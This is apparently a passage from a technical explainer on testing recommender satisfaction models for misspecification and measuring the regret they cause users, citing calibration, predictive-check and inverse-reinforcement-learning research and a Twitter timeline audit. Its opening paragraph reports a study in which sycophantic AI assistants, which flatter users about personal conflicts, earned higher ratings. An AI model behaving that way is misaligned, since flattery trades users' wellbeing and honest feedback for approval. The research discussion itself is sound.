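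Later experiments with people help explain why ratings push models in this direction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), participants talked to either a sycophantic or a less agreeable assistant about personal conflicts. They rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use that assistant again, but those answers also left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, but a developer who did would reward answers that made people less willing to reconcile.

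## Testing whether the model fits its users

Averages can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose two groups of viewers are the same size, and 80% of one group and 40% of the other are satisfied. A satisfaction model predicts a 60% chance of satisfaction for every viewer. Overall, 60% are satisfied, so the ratio of predicted to observed satisfaction is a perfect 1. Engineers will find the error only if they check each group separately.

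### Calibration by group

Yu and colleagues describe an uncorrected TikTok model that overstated dislikes by 6% overall. But it understated them by 7% among the quarter of users least likely to answer a survey, and overstated them by 16% among the next least likely quarter.

In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) suggest that analysts define as many groups as they can think of by splitting the data on features that probably matter. For a satisfaction model, the best splits are those where the response model might fail, such as short versus long videos, or videos that viewers chose versus videos that autoplay started. The team also offers an algorithm that generates groups automatically. It picks a feature at random, splits the users at its median, keeps one half at random and repeats until about ten users remain. The test includes every group along the way.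 Neither method can find an error that depends on something the platform doesn't record.

Small groups often look badly calibrated by chance, so the team measures both the size of the error and the evidence for it. Sort a group's $n$ survey answers by predicted satisfaction $\hat s_i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 otherwise. Then calculate

$$D = \max_{p \le q}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=p}^{q}(y_i - \hat s_i)\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat s_i(1-\hat s_i)}$$

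$D$ is the largest total error over any range of scores, so overestimates at one end can't cancel underestimates at the other. Dividing it by $\sigma$, the noise expected from a calibrated model, measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that both have a $D$ of 0.05, which is 20 times $\sigma$ for one and twice $\sigma$ for the other. Only the first is clearly miscalibrated, because $D$ averages about $1.6\sigma$ even for a calibrated model. Guy and colleagues then report the worst group, after adjusting each group for its noise. They found that the result was mostly noise without the adjustment.

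If a platform tests 100 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five groups will fail even when the model is perfect. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a group fails only if its average is about 3.5 standard errors from the prediction, instead of 2. This stricter threshold requires more answers, which are hard to get when few people reply to surveys. For a five-point error to count as a failure in a group predicted at 60%, the platform would need about 1,160 answers from that group, or 58,000 surveys at a 2% reply rate.

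This correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap. An alternative is to simulate survey answers from the model's predictions, find the worst-fitting group, and repeat this a thousand times. If the worst-fitting group in the real data fits worse than those in 95% of the simulations, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Tax and colleagues avoid choosing groups. Their method, which Meta uses on hundreds of models, trains decision trees to find regions where the original model's predictions are off and correct them. The trees take the original prediction as one of their inputs. Correcting one region can make predictions worse in another, so the method repeats the process on the corrected predictions until they stop improving on held-out data. For 24 of 27 models tested live, it did significantly better than Platt scaling, which applies a single curve to everyone's scores. These are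 Meta's own results, but they suggest that errors specific to certain regions are common.

The result of a calibration test depends on the label. The completion model from the earlier example is perfectly calibrated for both cliffhangers and tutorials when tested against completions. Its predictions are 40 points too high for cliffhangers and 20 points too low for tutorials when tested against survey answers from representative viewers.

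### Simulating the logs

Survey answers are scarce, and a platform has far more behaviour to test against. A posterior predictive check uses the fitted model to generate artificial logs and compares them with the real ones:

1. Fit the model to the logs, which gives a posterior distribution over its parameters.
2. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior and simulate a complete log, in which the same users see the same videos in the same positions.
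3. Calculate a chosen statistic from the simulated log.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

If a statistic's real value would be very rare in the simulated logs, the model doesn't fit. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) points out that any statistic can be used. The model doesn't have to be Bayesian either. For models of how people choose between options, *Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (2018) draws parameters from the estimated sampling distribution instead of from a posterior.

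A useful statistic for a satisfaction model is the number of long watches followed by a press of "not interested", because the two signals contradict each other. Suppose a platform has used surveyed views to estimate how satisfaction affects each signal:

| | Satisfied viewers | Dissatisfied viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views | 60% | 40% |
| Watch for a long time | 80% | 20% |
| Press "not interested" | 0.1% | 2% |

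The model assumes that satisfaction is the only link between the two signals, so among dissatisfied viewers, those who watched for a long time are no more likely to press the button than those who left. In 100,000 views, the expected number of long watches followed by a press is

$$100{,}000 \times (0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.02) = 208$$

Suppose a thousand simulated logs each contain between 130 and 290 such views, a range that reflects both chance and uncertainty about the parameters, while the real log contains 430. Something besides satisfaction must connect long watching with the button. Perhaps viewers who sit through a cliffhanger feel cheated and press it in anger, or perhaps the app displays the button more prominently at the end of a video. The check shows that the model is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

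The check can only detect a misfit that affects the chosen statistic. The same model predicts 56,000 long watches and 860 presses in total, so a check on either number would pass if the real log had the same totals. In *Inferring signed social networks from contact patterns* (2026), the model reproduced the average number of contacts per individual well (p = 0.81) but produced far too few highly connected individuals (p < 0.01). *Ordinal Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Recommendation* (2020) also reports a misfit at the extremes. It compares two models of how often people play songs, and one of them couldn't reproduce the listeners who had played a song more than 50 times.

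A model tends to fit the data it was trained on better than new data, so checking it on held-out data is a more demanding test. *Estimating Social Influence from Observational Data* (2022) hides some of each user's connections from the model, then compares simulated connections with the hidden ones. The ideal result is a p-value near 0.5, which means the model explains the hidden data about as well as it does data it generated itself.

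Passing a check is much weaker evidence about a model's fit than failing one. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) treats a failed check as a strong sign of trouble, but warns that a badly wrong posterior can pass, for example one that has collapsed onto a single best-fitting value. A simpler case is the completion model, which reproduces the finishing rates of tutorials and cliffhangers exactly and so always passes a check on those rates.

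### Estimates that should agree

Econometricians have tests that don't require simulated logs. One is Halbert White's information matrix test, which compares $H$, the curvature of the log-likelihood, with $J$, the variance of its slope. The two are equal when the model is correct. For each user, the test adds the square of the slope to the second derivative, averages the result over all users, and divides by its standard error. A result far from zero means that the model is misspecified.

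For a simple model, the test compares the variance the model predicts with the variance in the data. Suppose 500 users each watch ten videos, and the model assumes that everyone finishes any video with the same probability, which the data puts at one half. The model then predicts that the number of videos a user finishes has a variance of $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. If two views by the same user have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the actual variance is 4.75. The difference is 2.25, and with 500 users its standard error is 0.15, so the model fails by 15 standard errors.

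On a large platform, almost every model will fail the test. With ten million users, a correlation of only 0.001 would make the model fail by 21 standard errors, yet $J$ would exceed $H$ by less than 1% and the model's stated margins of error would be almost exactly right. The ratio of $J$ to $H$ is therefore more informative than the p-value. The test also misses the same errors as a predictive check on completions, because both measure only the fit to recorded behaviour.

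Another approach is to estimate one quantity in two ways that should agree if the model is right. In the position example from earlier, a two-tower model that couldn't distinguish a strong video from a weak one estimated that second place lowers the log-odds of a click by 2.45. Comparing each video with itself in the two positions gives the true figure of 1. With 10,000 pages of data, the two standard errors add up to less than 0.1, so the gap can't be due to chance and the model must be missing something.

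Econometricians call this comparison a Hausman test when one of the two estimates is the most precise available under the model. The variance of the difference then equals the difference between the two variances, so the standard error is easy to calculate.

Agreement proves little, because an error in the model may move both estimates by the same amount. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, provide an example from Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on X rate each other's fact-checks. The algorithm explains reviewer $i$'s rating of note $j$ as

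$$r_{ij} = q_j + u_i v_j$$

where $q_j$ is the note's quality, $u_i$ the reviewer's ideology and $v_j$ the note's political leaning. The fitted model has to treat some ideology as neutral, and the team estimated how far this neutral point had shifted from the true one. One estimate came from the notes and the other from the reviewers. The two agree when ratings really follow the formula.

The team then simulated ratings that broke the formula in three ways. The table shows how much each estimate of the shift changed for each unit of change in the reviewers' average ideology. It also shows how far the ten top-ranked notes fell short of the ten best in true quality.

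| How reviewers really rated | Shift, from notes | Shift, from reviewers | Quality lost, neutral reviewers | Quality lost, skewed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the formula | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1% | 21% |
| By distance from their own position | 0.39 | 0.19 | 14% | 16% |
| By the formula plus a term in $u_i^2 v_j^2$ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 12% | 50% |
| By the formula plus an unrelated taste | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1% | 44% |

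The two estimates diverged only when reviewers rated by distance. With the squared term they agreed closely, even though the ranking lost 12% of the available quality when the reviewers were neutral on average and half of it when they were skewed. A platform couldn't run this comparison on real ratings, because both estimates require the true ideologies or leanings, which are known only in a simulation.

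### Robots that notice when they don't understand

The tests so far judge a model against a whole dataset. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that can work from a single action. The robots in the paper learn what a person wants from how the person moves their arms. The method is meant to detect when none of a robot's hypotheses explain what the person did.

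Instead of fixing the consistency parameter $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula, the robot infers it along with the person's preferences $\theta$. For a movement $x$ of the arm,

$$P(\theta, \beta \mid x) \propto P(x \mid \theta, \beta)\,P(\theta, \beta), \qquad P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top \Phi(x)}$$

$\Phi(x)$ lists the features the robot models, such as the arm's distance from the table, and $\theta$ measures how much the person minds each one. If the movement looks nearly ideal under some $\theta$, a high $\beta$ fits best. If it looks haphazard under every $\theta$, the posterior favours a low $\beta$. The team calls the inferred $\beta$ situational confidence and fixes the length of $\theta$ so that values of $\beta$ are comparable.

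Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Feature known to the robot? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right preference with high confidence, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
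| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence that some people were avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | An unclear answer from one demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

The third row is the most worrying because the robot had a wrong explanation that fitted some of the demonstrations well. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. In the last row, the robot knew the feature, but its definition didn't match human habits. The mathematically ideal path drops straight to the table and stays there, while people lowered the cup gradually.

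The team also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. A full calculation would be too slow, so the robot estimates $\beta$ from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the known feature, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is the weight people give to their own effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but inefficiently, so $\hat\beta$ is small and the robot learns little from the push.

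Bobu and colleagues tested this on another 12 people, in two tasks where the robot's model included the relevant feature and two where it didn't. Estimating $\beta$ significantly reduced regret compared with fixing it when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it was included. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot understood them or completed the task as they wanted.

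This is good evidence that the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lessons, though only in simple tasks with a few features. The method doesn't teach the robot the missing feature. The robot also needed examples of pushes for which the researchers already knew whether it had the relevant feature, so that it could learn which values of $\hat\beta$ count as low.

### Ten choices between tutorials and sports

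Bobu and colleagues worked only with robots, so applying their method to recommenders is an inference. It seems reasonable, because recommenders often use the same choice formula. An important difference is that people who pick a video, unlike people who guide a robot, usually aren't trying to teach the system anything.

Imagine a user who chooses between a tutorial and a sports video ten times, and picks the tutorial six times. In fact the user always picks the shorter video. The recommender doesn't consider length and has only two hypotheses, that the user would rate tutorials one star higher than sports or one star lower. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, a user picks the preferred kind 95% of the time, and each choice multiplies the odds by $e^3$ in one direction or the other. Six choices for tutorials and four against leave

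$$e^{3 \times (6-4)} = e^6 \approx 403$$

The recommender is 403 to 1 in favour of a preference that doesn't exist.

Now let $\beta$ be either 0 or 3, with equal prior probability. When $\beta = 0$, every choice is a coin toss. Compared with the hypothesis that the user prefers tutorials and has a $\beta$ of 3, the data favours coin tosses by

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{0.953^6 \times 0.047^4} \approx 258$$

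Tutorials and sports are equally likely to be the favourite if $\beta = 0$, so the overall odds in favour of tutorials fall from 403:1 to about 1.004:1. The recommender rightly infers almost nothing about the user's taste.

A low $\beta$ has several possible causes. This user might be indifferent, might slightly prefer tutorials (a $\beta$ of 0.4 makes these choices only 1.2 times as likely as a $\beta$ of 0 does), or might care about something the model leaves out. Two people with opposite tastes who share an account would look much the same. The low estimate could also be due to chance. In ten choices, about one in 1,200 users with a true $\beta$ of 3 would pick the preferred kind six times or fewer, so among a million such users, more than 800 would look this inconsistent.

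The errors can show whether a feature is missing. If a user is indifferent, nothing else about the videos should predict their choices. This user picked the shorter video ten times out of ten, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 times. The recommender can add the hypothesis that the user prefers the shorter video by one star, with a $\beta$ of 3. The ten choices are 630 times as likely under this hypothesis as under coin tosses.

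The problem of many comparisons also applies here. If engineers try 50 features unrelated to the user's choices, there is about a 9% chance that at least one will match all ten choices, in one direction or the other. They should therefore check whether length also predicts the user's next ten choices before relying on it.

A recommender can make the same kind of mistake as the robot that confused one kind of caution with another. Suppose the user always chooses the shorter video, and the tutorial was the shorter one all ten times. The user then picks ten tutorials out of ten, and a $\beta$ of 3 with a preference for tutorials makes those choices 630 times as likely as coin tosses would, the same ratio as before. Situational confidence is high even though the hypothesis is wrong, and the recommender may start suggesting hour-long tutorials. To distinguish the two explanations, the platform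 has to offer some choices between a long tutorial and a short sports video. Bobu and colleagues note more generally that a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all the data when the data is more varied.

### What to do after a failed test

The most direct response is to ask the user. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should stop and ask for clarification when $\beta$ is below a threshold for every hypothesis. A recommender could ask this user whether they want shorter videos. Only users whose behavior the model fits poorly would get such a question, so it would annoy fewer people than a general survey, and the answers would be more likely to be informative.

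Some systems already revise their model of a user after a complaint. Kim, Islam and Goel describe one such agent, SAMI, in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). SAMI has suggested social connections to more than 11,000 users of an online master's programme at Georgia Tech, based on their introductions. If SAMI wrongly infers that someone born in Seoul lives there, the user can tell it. The revised design then finds the step where the mistake occurred, corrects the record and explains the change. This is easier than correcting a satisfaction model, because people know where they live but may not know why they choose particular videos.

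Engineers can also add the missing feature, such as video length if calibration fails for long videos or length predicts the model's errors. But each addition makes the next test harder to fail. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with flexible models, because some hypothesis will nearly always explain a few actions reasonably well. A platform that adds features therefore needs more data, and more varied data, to test its model again.

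When no fix is available, the system can rely less on the score. A robot that averages over $\beta$ does this automatically, because an action it can't explain leaves its earlier beliefs almost unchanged. It can also ignore the correction and carry on with its task. This is harder for a recommender, which must still put something at the top of the page. If engineers reduce the weight on estimated satisfaction, predicted clicks and watch time will count for more, and these may favour the same cliffhangers. A safer fallback would be a simple average of survey answers for each kind of video, where enough answers exist.

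### What behaviour alone can't reveal

None of the behavioural tests detects consistent mistakes. If someone picks cliffhangers over tutorials 19 times in 20 and regrets it each time, a model with a preference for cliffhangers and a $\beta$ of 3 fits their choices very well. Situational confidence measures only how consistent the choices are, so it is high here. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that even when $\beta$ is low, the method can't show whether the model lacks a feature or the Boltzmann formula misdescribes how people choose.

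Gamba and colleagues prove a stronger result for ratings. In their formula, subtract any number $\gamma$ from every reviewer's ideology and add $\gamma v_j$ to every note's quality. The ratings don't change:

$$(q_j + \gamma v_j) + (u_i - \gamma)\,v_j = q_j + u_i v_j$$

However, the ranking of the notes can change. In their example, a left-leaning note with a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1 competes with a right-leaning note with a quality of 0.6 and a leaning of 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the qualities become −0.2 and 1.6, and the worse note ranks first. Both versions predict identical ratings, so any calculation that uses only the ratings must give the same answer for both. The problem arises even though the formula is exactly right, so no test for misspecification would detect it.

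The same algebra applies to temptation. Let $q_j$ be how satisfying a video is, $v_j$ how tempting it is and $u_i$ how easily a user gives in to temptation, and suppose that what people watch depends on $q_j + u_i v_j$. A tutorial with a satisfaction of 0.7 and no temptation is more satisfying than a cliffhanger with a satisfaction of 0.4 and a temptation of 1. If the cliffhanger's satisfaction were 0.9 instead and every user's $u_i$ were lower by 0.5, the cliffhanger would be more satisfying, but everyone would watch exactly the same things. Predictive checks, the information matrix test and situational confidence would therefore all give the same results in both cases.

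To choose between them, a platform needs information beyond the behavioural data. Gamba and colleagues suggest having experts judge some notes, or using direct signs of quality such as whether a note cites sources. Survey answers can provide this information for videos. In this example, representative answers about the cliffhanger alone would be enough, because they would show whether its satisfaction is 0.4 or 0.9, which determines $\gamma$ for every other video.

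## Measuring how much the error costs users

A platform can know that its satisfaction model is wrong without knowing how much its users lose. It can measure the damage in three ways. Prediction error is the gap between estimated and true satisfaction. Preference distance compares a user's inferred preferences with their true ones, ignoring errors that can't change any choice. Regret measures only the satisfaction users lose because the platform acts on the model. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

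### Large errors that cost nothing

Suppose a platform has to pick one of three videos, which satisfy 70%, 65% and 20% of viewers. The table compares three sets of predictions. To calculate the distance between the true set and a predicted one, we subtract each set's average from its three numbers, rescale the results so that their squares add up to one, and take half the straight-line distance between the two sets. The distance runs from 0, when the preferences match, to 1, when they are exact opposites.

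| Predictions | Mean error | Distance | Regret | Regret if the user has already seen the first video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64, 0.66, 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.065 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first model is off by only 2.3 points on average, but its errors affect the top two videos. It recommends the second video, so five fewer viewers in every hundred are satisfied. The second model overrates everything by 20 points and still recommends the best video, although the first two videos would wrongly pass a cut-off of 0.75. The third model has the largest error, which does no harm as long as the best video is available, but once the user has seen that video, the model recommends the worst one.

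Small errors do put a ceiling on regret. If no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$, the best video can be underrated by at most $\epsilon$ and the chosen one overrated by at most $\epsilon$. The chosen video has the higher estimate, so

$$s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{chosen}} \;\le\; (s_{\text{best}} - \hat s_{\text{best}}) + (\hat s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{chosen}}) \;\le\; 2\epsilon$$

The largest error in the first set is 0.06, so its regret can't exceed 0.12. But a platform that infers satisfaction from behaviour doesn't know $\epsilon$. At best it knows how well its response model predicts clicks and watch time, and it needs to know what a small prediction error implies about the error in its satisfaction estimates.

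### How far a wrong response model can mislead

Theorists have studied this question in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's actions to infer a reward function that assigns each outcome a number expressing how much they want it. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate treat the assumed response model as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into behaviour. The person's actual behaviour follows another function, $g$. The learner is given the behaviour $g(R^*)$ that the true reward function $R^*$ produces, and infers a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed model, so that $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$.

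The assumed model is robust to this misspecification if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ can produce any behaviour that $g$ can, and that the learner would find an equivalent reward function if $f$ were correct. Skalse and Abate consider two reward functions equivalent if they have the same best course of action or, in a stricter sense, if they rank all possible courses of action in the same order.

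Using the wrong positive value for the consistency parameter $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula is a common mistake, but Skalse and Abate prove that it is harmless by the stricter standard, because it only rescales the inferred differences in satisfaction. The proof assumes that the same $\beta$ applies to all of a person's choices, so it doesn't cover a user who chooses carefully among tutorials and impulsively among cliffhangers.

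A yes-or-no definition can't distinguish a slight error from a serious one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace equivalence with a distance $d$ and require that

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

Their distance, called STARC, removes the differences between reward functions that can't affect any decision, rescales what is left of each function to a length of one, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The table above uses the version for a single choice. Without the first two steps, the distance would be misleading. It could be large after doubling every reward, which changes no decision, and would be tiny after reversing a set of very small rewards, which reverses every decision.

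If a response model is continuous, as the Boltzmann formula is, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can produce distances of almost 1. For example, a nearly indifferent reader who would give an article 3.01 stars and a piece of gossip 3.00 picks the article 50.25% of the time when $\beta$ is 1. If a catchier headline lowers this to 49.75%, the platform infers the opposite preference and the distance is 1, but the regret is only a hundredth of a star.

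Mistakes about how users weigh the future can do more harm. People usually count tomorrow's rewards at less than today's, and the discount rate (by convention, the fraction at which they count them) is hard to measure. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed rate is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which the paper describes as very large. Suppose a late-night episode gives a user 9 units of enjoyment tonight and causes 10 units of tiredness tomorrow. If the user counts tomorrow at 90%, the two cancel and the user is indifferent. A platform that knows about the enjoyment but assumes a rate of 95% will infer from the indifference that the tiredness is only 9.47 units. At the user's real rate, that estimate would make the episode worth 0.47 units, so the platform might recommend it over something the user would actually enjoy a little.

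With an assumed rate of 91%, the error shrinks to about 0.1 units. If the enjoyment and the tiredness were a hundred times larger, the error would be about 10 units. Because the theorem allows rewards of any size, no error in the rate is small enough to be safe. A similar theorem applies if the model is slightly wrong about what happens after each action, such as what autoplay would have shown next.

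Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning should be used cautiously when the aim is to find out what people want. They also suggest avoiding some of the results by ruling out implausible reward functions in advance, provided the true one is not excluded.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two theorems about how errors in a model of human responses affect the inferred reward, one alarming and one reassuring. They represent what a person wants with parameters $\theta$ and measure the inference error as the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. They measure the response model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between how people act and how the model predicts they will act.

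The alarming theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, people's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct such behaviour by changing it only at the exact actions in the data. In their example, people pick a number between 0 and 1 as the model predicts, except that those with one extreme preference are a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the number the learner observed. Nobody has a bias tailored to a dataset in this way, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

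The reassuring theorem adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards as the parameters change, by at least some constant $c$, so that the data clearly favours one set of preferences. Then, averaging over datasets,

$$E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\left[K(\pi^*, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the true behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed behaviour and $K$ is the divergence between them. Halving the error in the response model halves the bound on the squared error in the preferences.

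The paper also bounds the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. For people who are more short-sighted than the model assumes, the bound is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ the assumed and true discount rates. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the formula gives 100. Even a model that assumed people act at random would have a divergence of at most $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. The formula shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the bias, but it is too loose to be a practical guarantee.

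The experiments are more informative about typical errors. In small grid worlds, simulated people headed for a goal of unknown value. They had to get past lava and a nearer, smaller reward, and they sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In every case, a small error in the response model led to a small error in the inferred preference.

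Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained one policy to imitate all ten. As they gradually shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and every change brought the assumed model closer to how people played. An engineer who adds one realistic bias but overlooks another may not see such steady improvement.

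The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every possible reward function, so one person who is almost indifferent, or whose huge rewards almost cancel, is enough to make it fail. Hong and colleagues' positive result is an average for one true set of preferences, under an assumption that rules out many of the hard cases. The papers also measure error with different distances. When the reader's preference changes from 0.01 stars for the article to 0.01 stars against it, the STARC distance is the largest possible, while the distance between parameters is almost zero.

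Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provides, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that log-concavity can fail even in a simple navigation problem, and warn against relying on the bound when it does. This limitation is serious for satisfaction models. If the satisfaction and the temptation of a cliffhanger can be swapped without changing what anyone watches, the log-probability doesn't curve in that direction, so the constant $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

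Neither paper measures regret. Hong and colleagues explain that a learner may use the inferred preferences in situations it hasn't seen, and that a small disagreement can cause a large loss in some situations. A platform, however, can list the videos it might show tonight, so it can try to measure the loss directly.

### What Twitter users said about their timelines

One direct approach is to ask people about both the items a platform chose for them and the items it could have shown instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this without Twitter's help. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each person, and covered the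 screen so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same moment, the team collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed.

Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated the tweet's leaning and said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side and how it made them feel about each side. The comparison is strong because the same people judged both sets at the same time. The team had also registered its hypotheses in advance.

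| Effect of the algorithm, compared with the newest tweets | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |

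All these effects are statistically significant. Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more than a plain list of new tweets, and they liked its political choices less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A platform that measured satisfaction by time spent would have concluded that users were much more satisfied than they said they were.

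The −0.18 compares the algorithm's choices with the newest tweets, while regret would compare them with the best available tweets. The newest tweets are unlikely to be the best, so the regret on political tweets was probably larger.

To see what a better ranking might look like, the team sorted each reader's roughly twenty tweets by whether the reader wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This list contained less anger, sadness, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list. Readers' feelings about either side also didn't differ significantly between the two lists.

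Satisfying users more can therefore narrow what they see. The audit also tested a slightly modified rule that used hostility to break ties between tweets a user liked equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets in each pool, so a platform with thousands of candidates might find more civil tweets from the other side.

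The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and rating twenty tweets one by one isn't like scrolling past them. The audit also captured only a single moment. In a field experiment published in 2023, Guess and others changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and measured their political feelings between two weeks and three months later. According to the audit, they found no significant effect on polarisation. That casts doubt on whether the momentary change in feelings about opponents lasts, but it doesn't settle whether users were getting tweets they wanted.

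### Predicted and realised gains

A platform can make a similar comparison with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old recommender or a new one. If it also surveys users in both groups, it can compare the gain in satisfaction that the model predicts with the gain that users report. Write $E_{\text{new}}$ and $E_{\text{old}}$ for averages over what each group saw. The predicted gain minus the realised gain is then

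$$E_{\text{new}}[\hat s - s] \;-\; E_{\text{old}}[\hat s - s]$$

An error that is the same for both recommenders cancels out, as it did for the model that overrated all three videos by 20 points. The remaining error reflects how much the new recommender favours overrated items.

Suppose the old recommender shows tutorials and cliffhangers equally often, and a new one built on completions shows cliffhangers 80% of the time. The model predicts satisfaction of 0.50 for tutorials and 0.80 for cliffhangers, but the true figures are 0.70 and 0.40.

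| | Old | New | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted satisfaction | 0.65 | 0.74 | +0.09 |
| True satisfaction | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 |

With 1,000 answers from each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a fall of nine points would be easy to detect. Most changes to a recommender have much smaller effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change, the platform would need about 39,000 answers from each group. At a 2% reply rate, it would have to send nearly two million surveys per group.

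Even a test of that size can mislead if the new recommender changes who replies to the survey or who is left to ask. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and over a month-long test the new recommender drives away 5% of users, all of them dissatisfied. Satisfaction among those who remain is 63%, an apparent gain of three points although nobody is happier. Surveying everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who left, would remove this error if they replied.

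Some harms appear only after a test has ended. A viewer may enjoy a late-night episode and resent it the next day, so a survey at the end of the episode will miss the regret. Authors also adapt to what a platform promotes, which Milli and colleagues mention as a limitation of their audit. An A/B test has the same limitation, because both groups of users choose from the same pool of posts. If a new ranking eventually led authors to write angrier posts, both groups would see them, and the difference between the groups would understate the harm.

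Finally, the test measures only the gain over the old recommender. If the best possible system would satisfy 75% of users, a rise from 55% to 57% still leaves a regret of 18 points. To estimate what better recommendations could achieve, the platform also needs survey answers about items that neither recommender would have chosen, so it must show some of them at random.

### Simulated users

Researchers can measure regret exactly by simulating users. They specify what satisfies each user and how the user behaves, then compare a recommender's choices with the best ones. This works well for exposing faults in a method.

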